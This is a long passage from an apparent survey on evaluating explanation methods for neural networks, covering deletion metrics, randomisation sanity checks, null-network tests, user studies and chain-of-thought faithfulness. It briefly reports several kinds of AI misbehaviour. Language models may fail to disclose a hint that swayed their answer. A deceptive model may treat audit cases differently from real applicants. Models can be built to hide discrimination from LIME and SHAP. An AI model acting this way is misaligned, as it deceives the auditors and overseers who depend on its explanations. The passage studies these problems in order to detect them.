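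*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that the geometry of the map still affects the score. The paper blurs finished maps, or spreads each local maximum over its neighbourhood, without using the network, so this processing can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which counts as a better score when the test removes the most important pixels first.

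This shows that a map can score higher without better access to the network, but the blurred maps may still be closer to the truth. Averaging neighbouring values can remove noise, just as averaging over pixels improved Zhang and colleagues' estimates of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also mentions that smoothing often improves results on infidelity, a measure that doesn't use gaps of any particular shape. We would need the correct map to find out whether the blurred maps are better.

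Some tests for language models partly remove each word in proportion to its attribution, instead of deleting the few words with the highest attributions. These tests have a related weakness, because they remove a different amount of information when an explanation gives every word a moderate score than when it concentrates on two words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalize a method unfairly, and it adjusts the test scores for the expected loss of information.

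### How far do the tests agree?

In an early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed an approach from psychology, where researchers test whether two questionnaires measure the same trait. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the scores that different metrics gave to maps from the same method. The correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

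Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric's scores for different explanation methods rise and fall together from one picture to the next. If they don't, the best method on one picture may be the worst on another, and a ranking based on a few pictures is not very reliable.

*DocXEval*, from October 2026, gives a more encouraging picture. Saifullah and colleagues evaluated 13 explanation methods on four networks and eight datasets of forms, receipts and other documents. They then calculated the rank correlations between the faithfulness metrics:

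| Metric | What it measures | Agreement with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Average drop in the score as top-ranked features disappear | Strong with several, including sufficiency |
| Sufficiency | Score that the top-ranked features preserve | Strong with several, including AOPC |
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether summed attributions track the effect of removing random sets | Strong with several, including AOPC |
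| Sensitivity-n | A related comparison for random sets of fixed sizes | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Infidelity, with added noise | Whether attributions predict the effect of noise | None |
| Monotonicity | Whether the score changes steadily in one direction | None |

Monotonicity failed because it gives only 0 or 1, and one small reversal in the curve is enough for a 0, so the result was 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave almost the same value to most methods. The version tested adds noise to the input, so this result is weak evidence about infidelity with words removed.

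The other metrics do agree, but this may be partly because they share a design. All the metrics that agreed strongly replaced features with the same baselines, so a poor choice of baseline would affect them all. Saifullah and colleagues also used these baselines to compute the explanations. The method that ranked highest for faithfulness was occlusion, which works much like the tests themselves. It slides a window over the input, replaces what is inside with the baseline and records the drop in the score.

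Even methods that scored well disagreed about what the network relied on. Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention were all among the four best methods for faithfulness. On one collection of scanned documents, raw attention indicated that LayoutLMv3 relied mostly on the image, which contained up to 80% of the most important features, while integrated gradients indicated that it relied mainly on the text. Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions depend on the method and recommend occlusion because of its scores.

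Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found lower agreement in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, where they applied eight metrics to explanations of uncertainty in networks that rate wines and read handwritten digits. Most of the metrics ranked the explanation methods consistently from sample to sample, but agreement between methods was low. The metrics cover properties as different as faithfulness, repeatability and compactness, so there is little reason to expect one method to score best on all of them.

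### Testing the tests

When metrics disagree, we want to know which to believe. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing the metrics themselves. It disturbs the input or the network and measures how the metric's scores change. The scores should stay nearly the same after a tiny disturbance and change after a drastic one. A metric that fails is too noisy or too insensitive to use.

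Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of Tomsett and colleagues' checks, distinguishes reliability, which means that a metric gives consistent results, from validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid metric must be reliable, but a reliable metric may not be valid. For example, a metric that only counted the bright pixels in a map could rank the methods in the same order on every picture without measuring whether they were right.

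Checking a metric's validity requires a standard from outside the metric. Shanklin and colleagues mention work by Chan and colleagues that compares metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. Random explanations are easy to produce, so this test can identify a useless metric. But the researchers must already have explanations they consider faithful, and a metric that passes might still not show which of two plausible explanations is more faithful, which is what people need it for.

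Tomsett and colleagues tried to build a stronger standard for judging metrics. In early experiments, they generated pictures from rules, as in tests of human visual reasoning, so they knew the correct maps. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results didn't match how the metrics behaved on complex ones. Metrics are therefore hard to evaluate for the same reason explanations are, which is that the correct maps for complex models aren't known.

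### What a good score means

A good deletion score shows only that, on the inputs tested, the network's score falls faster when the chosen baseline replaces the features this explanation ranks highest than when it replaces those another explanation ranks highest. This is useful to someone who wants to know what happens when those features disappear. It doesn't show that the attributions are in the right proportions, or that the network would respond the same way to a different replacement.

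Scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable either, because a high score may mean that the data were easy. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and concluded that explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features.

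The statement is even weaker if the method was built to score well on the test. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps that maximize the insertion area. They present this as principled, but that depends entirely on their assumption that the area measures a desirable property. A high insertion score then shows that the training worked. Measures they didn't train on provide better evidence, and they report that their maps also do well on some of these, including one for stability under small changes to the input.

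A developer can get some of the same advantage without training by choosing the test after seeing the results. Picard and colleagues warn that people could pick a baseline to favour a particular method. They used 11 baselines, so deletion and insertion together offer 22 possible comparisons. In the linear example, the gradient map wins the test with noise and integrated gradients wins the test with zeros, so a seller of either method could truthfully claim a win by reporting only the favourable test.

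## Does the explanation change when the network changes, and only then?

A researcher can also test an explanation by altering the network instead of the input. If the explanation reflects what the network does, it should change when the network is replaced by one that works differently, and stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A program that traces outlines without using the network fails the first condition, because it draws the same picture of a horse for every network. Random noise fails the second, since it differs each time the program runs, even if the network hasn't changed.

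### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and computed the attribution maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same after the change cannot show what the trained network learned. In one test, they started at the output and randomised one layer or block after another until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights.

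In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map gives no information about how scans relate to diagnoses.

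The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed when weights were randomized, whichever layers they were in. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the network was trained or completely random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still covered most of the digit in a picture of a handwritten zero.

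For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

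Both methods multiply something by the input, which explains the result. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product with any gradient is zero. If a picture shows a white digit on a black background, the map will have the shape of the digit even when the gradients are random, with only the signs inside the digit scrambled.

With a black baseline, even exact Shapley values would give a black pixel zero for every network. The surviving digit shape therefore follows from the choice of baseline and does not prove that integrated gradients is wrong. But a viewer could easily take the shape as a sign that the network recognised the digit.

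Even a method that doesn't multiply by the input can produce outlines from a random network. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that slides a single filter of 3 by 3 weights over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative of the output l with respect to the pixel in row i and column j is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

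Here w contains the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. The derivative therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform patch of the picture they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

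### Did the pictures decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of a randomisation test depends on the pictures used. In pictures of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it too, in which case the correct map highlights the digit both before and after randomisation. Similar maps are then not evidence about the explanation method. Ordinary photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

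They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which pictures researchers use to compare the maps. To separate the two influences, they average the difference between the maps over several tasks that could have produced the same picture:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

S(x; M) is the map for picture x and network M. M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that x belongs to task t. The original test is the special case with a single, natural task.

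Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of an image than a random network would. In one, they placed a photograph from one group of five classes, such as an espresso, next to a photograph from a second group, such as a baboon. The correct label was always the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained to about 77% accuracy, but both photographs for a random network. In another task, they added rectangles or circles to pictures of digits. The maps highlighted whichever the network had learned to name, the shape or the digit.

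So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but the evidence is mostly a set of example maps, and the method still failed on other pictures. If a map is the same with and without training, people can't learn anything about the training from it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. On their tasks, the plain gradient map and guided backpropagation both pass.

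*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) addresses another dispute, over the order in which the test randomises the layers. When only the layers near the output are random, the layers below them still detect the same patterns in the picture and contribute to the score. A correct map should therefore keep some of its old shape, but nobody knows how much. The result is easier to interpret when the whole network is random.

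Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity measures on pairs of random maps and found values close to zero, which is the result they hope for when the weights change. A program that returned noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the test, and adding noise to a real method's maps could improve the method's score.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from a good result than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network whose maps changed substantially when its weights were random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The maps probably depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

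### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hundred tests will produce five false alarms on average.

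*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation a "dead salmon" when a method finds it in a null network, meaning one known to lack the mechanism in question. Its simplest example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over the words of each sentence. When they tested whether this activity correlated with the review being positive, some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activity as input, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

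A stricter significance threshold would probably remove the weak correlations in the random BERT. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with a hundred tests each correlation needs a p-value of 0.05% or less.

But correcting for the number of tests can't remove a real effect. Different words produce different activity even in a random network, so a probe can learn to recognise the activity produced by a review that contains "terrible". More reviews would only strengthen the evidence that the probe beats guessing. The mistake is to conclude that the network has learned to compute sentiment, when it has only passed on information that was already in the words.

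The better comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on B null networks and counting how many of them do at least as well as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

T_obs is the score for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and T_b is the score for null network b. If a probe reaches 80% on the trained network and 4 of 100 random networks also reach 80%, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If none of them does, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, the smallest value possible with 100 random networks. With 20 networks the smallest value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result can be significant at the 0.05 level even with that few.

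Twenty random networks are too few if someone tests every layer. For twelve layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0042, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 random networks.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks in each:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with null networks |
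|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Better | Better by the final layers |

The null networks for the last task kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input, but had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers preserved more of the information than the random ones, so training contributed something. But in a comparison with guessing, information that was already in the embeddings would have seemed to come from the layers.

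BERT may have learned something about sentiment that the probe missed, because the probe was linear and used an average over all the words in a review. The later layers also showed a growing advantage over the random networks, although it was not significant.

Other methods also find explanations in random networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Text has topics and recurring words, and a random network preserves some of this structure, so a feature that responds to one topic may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. The paper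 also cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits, even in random networks.

The null-network test suits the claim that training produced a mechanism, but it is less suitable for attribution maps. For these, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of altering the input as the score T. A method that predicts these effects perfectly has a correlation of 1 for the trained network and for all 100 random ones, so p is 101/101, or 1, and the method fails. This happens because a random network also computes something, and an accurate method describes that accurately too. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *How Good is your Explanation?* that a method can score highly on faithfulness even for a random network.

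### The same prediction with a different map

An explanation should also stay the same when the network's behaviour stays the same, but attribution maps often change anyway. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Ghorbani and colleagues found that minor changes to a picture can make these maps unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues constructed inputs that left the network's output unchanged but altered the map in any way they chose.

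A function's value at a point doesn't determine its slope there. The function f(x) = 0.001 sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of zero. It equals zero at both x = 0 and x = π/1000 (about 0.003), but its derivative is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. A tiny change in the input therefore reverses the gradient map without changing the output.

Both maps are correct because they give the true derivative at each point. The instability comes from the function, and a method that hid it would give the wrong derivative. But neither map explains much about why the output is zero.

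Sometimes the instability comes from the explanation method. Schuster and Boge describe an experiment in which researchers added a constant to all the input data. The predictions stayed the same, but several kinds of attribution map changed. Suppose one network computes f(x) = x and receives the input 1. Another computes g(x) = x − 1 and has all its inputs raised by 1, so it receives 2. Both networks return 1 and have a gradient of 1, but gradient times input is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

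Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same two answers. If the user raises the second network's baseline to 1 along with its inputs, both networks get an attribution of 1. The two networks do the same thing with the same information, so the difference between their maps at a baseline of zero arises because the user did not adjust the second network's baseline.

It would be too strict to demand the same map for any two networks that make the same predictions, because one may recognise horses and the other a photographer's watermark. Fel and colleagues nevertheless use retrained networks to measure stability. They divide a dataset into k parts and train k networks, each of which leaves out one part. For each picture they compare the map from the network that never saw it with the maps from the others. If both networks in a pair classify the picture correctly, the distance δ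 between their maps goes into a set S₌. The first measure, mean generalizability, is

$$\text{MeGe}=\left(1+\frac{1}{|S_=|}\sum_{\delta\in S_=}\delta\right)^{-1}$$

Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have an average of 0.2, which gives a score of 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Identical maps give 1.

A program that traced outlines would get a perfect score, so Fel and colleagues add a second measure, relative consistency. They check how well a single threshold separates the distances in S₌ from the distances for pairs in which only one network is right. Every distance is zero for the outline tracer, so no threshold can separate the two sets.

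Both measures can still penalise a correct method. If one retrained network relies on the horse and another on the watermark, correct maps will differ even when both networks predict correctly, and the mean generalizability falls. Relative consistency has the opposite problem, because two networks might use the same animal's ears to make different predictions, so similar maps could both be correct. The measures therefore describe the explanation method and the training procedure together, which is useful for choosing a whole system but doesn't show whether a particular map is right.

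Fel and colleagues report higher scores on both measures for 1-Lipschitz networks, which had about the same accuracy as ordinary ones. The output of such a network can't change by more than its input does. This constraint limits the size of the derivatives, but not how quickly they change. The sine function above meets it because its slope never exceeds 1, yet its gradient map still flips.

### What an auditor can rely on

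If someone can change a map without changing the predictions, a map from the company that built the network is weak evidence about the network. Galinkin (2022) warns in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a designer with no interest in removing bias can supply explanations with whatever properties they like. Rawal and colleagues' fairwashing experiment, for example, used models whose discrimination was hidden from LIME or SHAP.

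Galinkin points out that many models perform about equally well, so people may choose among them by how pleasing their explanations are. In Caraker and colleagues' simulated lending system, many rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which retrained model was used. A lender could train several such models and keep the one whose reasons are easiest to defend, without tampering with any explanation.

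An auditor therefore needs access to the network, not just to its explanations, so that they can choose the explanation method and the cases. They can also change an applicant's recorded race or postcode and see whether the decision changes, which doesn't require an attribution. This test can also fail, because a deceptive model may treat artificial applicants differently from real ones. The auditor should therefore compare decisions about real applicants as well, and confirm that the network under test is the one the lender actually uses.

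### When is agreement between methods evidence?

An auditor could also run several explanation methods and trust whatever they agree on. Schuster and Boge defend this idea, which they trace to the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". They call agreement between methods explanatory robustness. If z is an input together with the network's prediction, and X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, they require

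$$d\bigl(X(z),\,\phi(\hat X(z))\bigr)<\varepsilon$$

where d measures the distance between explanations and φ converts the second explanation into a form that can be compared with the first. Agreement counts for little if the two methods also agree across cases that should have different explanations, so Schuster and Boge rule that out with a further condition.

The test that each method has to pass on its own beforehand is called explanation method robustness. For two cases z and z′ it requires

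$$d'(z,z')<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ d\bigl(X(z),X(z')\bigr)<\delta$$

$$d'(z,z')>\varepsilon'\ \Rightarrow\ d\bigl(X(z),X(z')\bigr)>\delta'$$

Here d′ measures how different the two cases are. The same conditions can apply to networks instead of cases. Guided backpropagation then violates the second condition, because it produced nearly the same map for two very different networks, one of which had random weights.

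The second condition also matters for adversarial examples, where a change too small for people to notice produces a completely different prediction. A method based only on how similar the pictures are may give both versions the same map and hide the network's weakness. Schuster and Boge therefore treat cases as different when the network's predictions for them differ. They also allow exceptions, since different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation.

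Schuster and Boge leave all the tolerances in the criteria to the context, so two people could both follow the criteria and still reach opposite verdicts on the same maps.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each of two methods identifies the most important feature correctly 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of ten other features at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 36% of the time, and they agree on the same wrong feature 1.6% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in about 96% of cases. But if the two are really the same method under different names, they always agree and are right only 60% of the time.

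Methods that look very different can be nearly the same. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous data, fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Galinkin describes a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that the two give the same explanation on average if they use the same Gaussian noise.

The mathematics is easy to see with one feature. If η is Gaussian noise with variance σ², the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average derivative:

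$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\eta,\,f(x+\eta)\bigr)}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f'(x+\eta)\bigr]$$

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, with a variance of 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give 6, while the plain derivative is 3. A user who wanted the plain derivative would get twice its value from either method, even though the two methods agree exactly.

Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar result by Ancona and colleagues. In ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each unit), one version of LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline both give the same map as gradient times input. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that methods of this family verify one another.

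Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't settle whether they are wrong either. Schuster and Boge report that SHAP and LIME rarely agreed in some studies and see this as a reason not to trust either method yet. But the two methods compute different quantities, so their disagreement shouldn't be treated as an error until someone has shown that they answer the same question.

Schuster and Boge also leave open how often explanations that meet their criteria are right, and suggest using benchmarks with known answers to find out. Consistency can't settle the matter, because a method can be consistently wrong. Suppose a method always returns the correct map, and a second method flips each of those maps from left to right. A horse on the left of the image then produces a bright region on the right. The flipped maps are wrong, but they change exactly when the correct maps do. The distance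 between two flipped maps is also the same as the distance between the originals, so the faulty method gets the same results as the correct one for weight randomisation, stability under retraining and method robustness. Two methods with this fault would even agree with each other. Failing such a test can rule a method out for some purpose, but detecting the flipped maps requires checking them against the network, for instance by removing the pixels they highlight and finding that the network still classifies the image as a horse.

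## Can people judge an explanation by what it helps them predict or decide?

The flipped maps would mislead anyone who used them to predict what the network will do. Some researchers test explanations by asking people to make such predictions. Others ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, or measure whether it improves their decisions.

These tests can give different results for the network that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark. Viewers will probably prefer the map that outlines the horse, but the map that highlights the watermark in the corner is more useful for predicting the network's answers on new pictures. If viewers only have to say which pictures contain horses, neither map helps, because they can see the horses for themselves.

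Simulatability is the usual name for how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's output. Testing it bears most directly on faithfulness, because people's predictions are checked against what the network actually outputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal. Researchers often measure something other than prediction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, 24 that measured how well users understood the model's behaviour and 23 that measured users' performance with the system.

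### Trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

Greater trust counts in favour of explanations only if people trust the systems that deserve it. Galinkin cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions an experiment with 60 participants in which meaningless explanations made it harder to see how well a system performed. In the husky experiment, by contrast, true explanations lowered trust because the classifier was bad, so they would have scored poorly on a test that treated more trust as better.

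### Do explanations improve decisions?

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation can improve results just by persuading people to defer to it.

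Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted.

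On the beer reviews, participants averaged 89% accuracy with the confidence score alone and 88% when LIME also explained the recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so they were more likely to accept its advice either way. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see those mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

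The logic questions also show that people's opinions of an explanation reveal little about its faithfulness. No automatic method produced usable explanations for these questions, so the researchers wrote their own with the help of a test-preparation book. These gave reasons for the answers but no information about how the network had chosen them. In one version, when the AI's confidence was low, participants saw arguments for both its first and second choices. Of these participants, 63% called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

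Later evidence also points to a small effect on decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. AI support with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support, but by only 0.09 over AI support without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. On the beer reviews, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be less than half a point.

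Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The effect of explanations may depend on whether people can learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies and compared each human-AI team with the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people saw explanations but never found out whether their decisions were right, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also got this feedback, the teams did better by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

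The score here can be negative even if the explanations did no harm. If people score 70% alone, the AI scores 90% and the team scores 85%, the people have gained 15 points, but the team is still worse than the AI. The evidence about feedback is also indirect, because only ten of the studies gave participants feedback and none compared the same task with and without it. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help them overall.

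An explanation's accuracy matters to some extent. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports that imperfect explanations affected both reliance on the AI and team performance in an experiment with 136 participants. But better decisions are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a false explanation can improve decisions by persuading people to follow a good AI. Decisions can also stay the same when the explanation is true, if people have no use for the information.

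### Two ways for an expert to be wrong

In medicine, researchers often compare an attribution map with where a specialist would look. Saporta and colleagues did this in 2022 with seven kinds of map for networks that read chest X-rays. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM did better than the others, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

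A newer study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), gives similar results for 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer, a newer kind of network. The result also depended on the disease. In X-rays from another American hospital, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts.

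These figures show how often a map is plausible to a radiologist. If the brightest point lies outside the outline, the map may be wrong, or the network may have used something else in the picture. Experts who judge by appearance can therefore reject a true explanation that looks odd or accept a false one that looks familiar.

Suppose a network relies on diseased tissue in 60 of 100 X-rays and on a hospital's marker in the corner in the other 40. An explanation method identifies the right one 80% of the time and otherwise highlights the wrong one. A radiologist accepts every map that highlights the tissue and rejects the rest:

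| What the network used | Map highlights the tissue: accepted | Map highlights the marker: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue (60 X-rays) | 48 true maps | 12 false maps |
| Marker (40 X-rays) | 8 false maps | 32 true maps |

Most of the rejected maps are true. The radiologist judges 60 maps correctly, the same as the number of X-rays where the network used the tissue. This number would not change if the method were right 99% of the time, so we can't use the radiologist's verdicts to tell how good the method is.

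Accepting false explanations can also make later judgements worse. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may adjust their beliefs to fit a wrong explanation and then find it even more convincing the next time.

### Predicting what the network will do

In a simulatability test, people study some explanations and then predict the network's answers to new inputs. A high score isn't enough, because they may not need the explanations. If a network labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, someone who just names the animal in each picture will predict about 95% of its answers. The result that matters is therefore the gain:

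$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

The inputs should also include cases where the network does something a person wouldn't expect. Haag's meta-analysis left out experiments in which people predict a model's output, so the small effect it found concerns decisions, not simulatability.

Galinkin describes a demanding version of this test by Arora and colleagues. Participants edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its classification while keeping the reviewer's opinion clear to a human reader. Someone who knows which words BERT relies on should be good at this. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients didn't help, but participants did significantly better with the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions.

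This is evidence that the attribution maps weren't much use for predicting BERT's behaviour. But the more useful explanation came from a different, much simpler model, so it can't show BERT's internal steps.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can write out reasons for their answers, either afterwards or beforehand, as step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought. Sun notes that people find free text more plausible than highlighted words, which makes how convincing an explanation looks an even worse guide to whether it can be trusted. But written reasons imply predictions about the model's answers, which a tester can check by changing the input.

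Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant's income is low. A tester can raise the income and run the model again. If it still recommends rejection, low income was at most part of the reason. The tester can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's first name. If this reverses the recommendation, the explanation left out something that mattered.

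In a related test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its explanation mentions the hint. Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 15 of those 60 explanations. It has then disclosed the hint's influence in a quarter of the cases where it switched.

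That rate needs a correction, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If 12 of the 60 answers would have changed to C without any hint, only about 48 changed because of the hint, and the true rate could be as high as 15 in 48, or 31%. The tester also has to look at the questions where the hint had no effect, since a model that mentioned every hint would otherwise get a perfect score. Even a good result covers only the hint, so the rest of the written reasoning could still have nothing to do with the answer. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking how reliable such measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

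### Scoring explanations by their predictions

A language model can also explain another network by running explanation methods on it and describing the results in ordinary sentences. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) call this agentic explanation. They worry that the language model will turn an unreliable SHAP result into a fluent and convincing story.

The FAX system splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the network. For example, a draft might include the claim that a game-playing network made a stone pickaxe to collect iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the network still makes the pickaxe. If it does, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

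To score the explanations, Kim and colleagues trained three networks to play Crafter, an open-world survival game, with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model, acting as the evaluator, reads an explanation and writes five predictions of the form "if the game state changed in this way, the network would do that". A program makes each change and runs the network. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true, here averaged over 41 situations:

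| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation methods | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with explanation methods, no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after the model reconsiders its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The explanations were almost perfectly fluent whether or not their predictions came true. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft made hardly any difference, so FAX's advantage came from testing the claims rather than rewriting them.

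The comparison favors FAX, however, because FAX tests its drafts by editing game states, and the benchmark scores explanations in the same way. Kim and colleagues also didn't check whether another system would improve if it could query the network as often as FAX does, but without testing particular claims. The same language model wrote the explanations and made the predictions, and no people took part, so the results don't show that the explanations would help a person predict what the network does.

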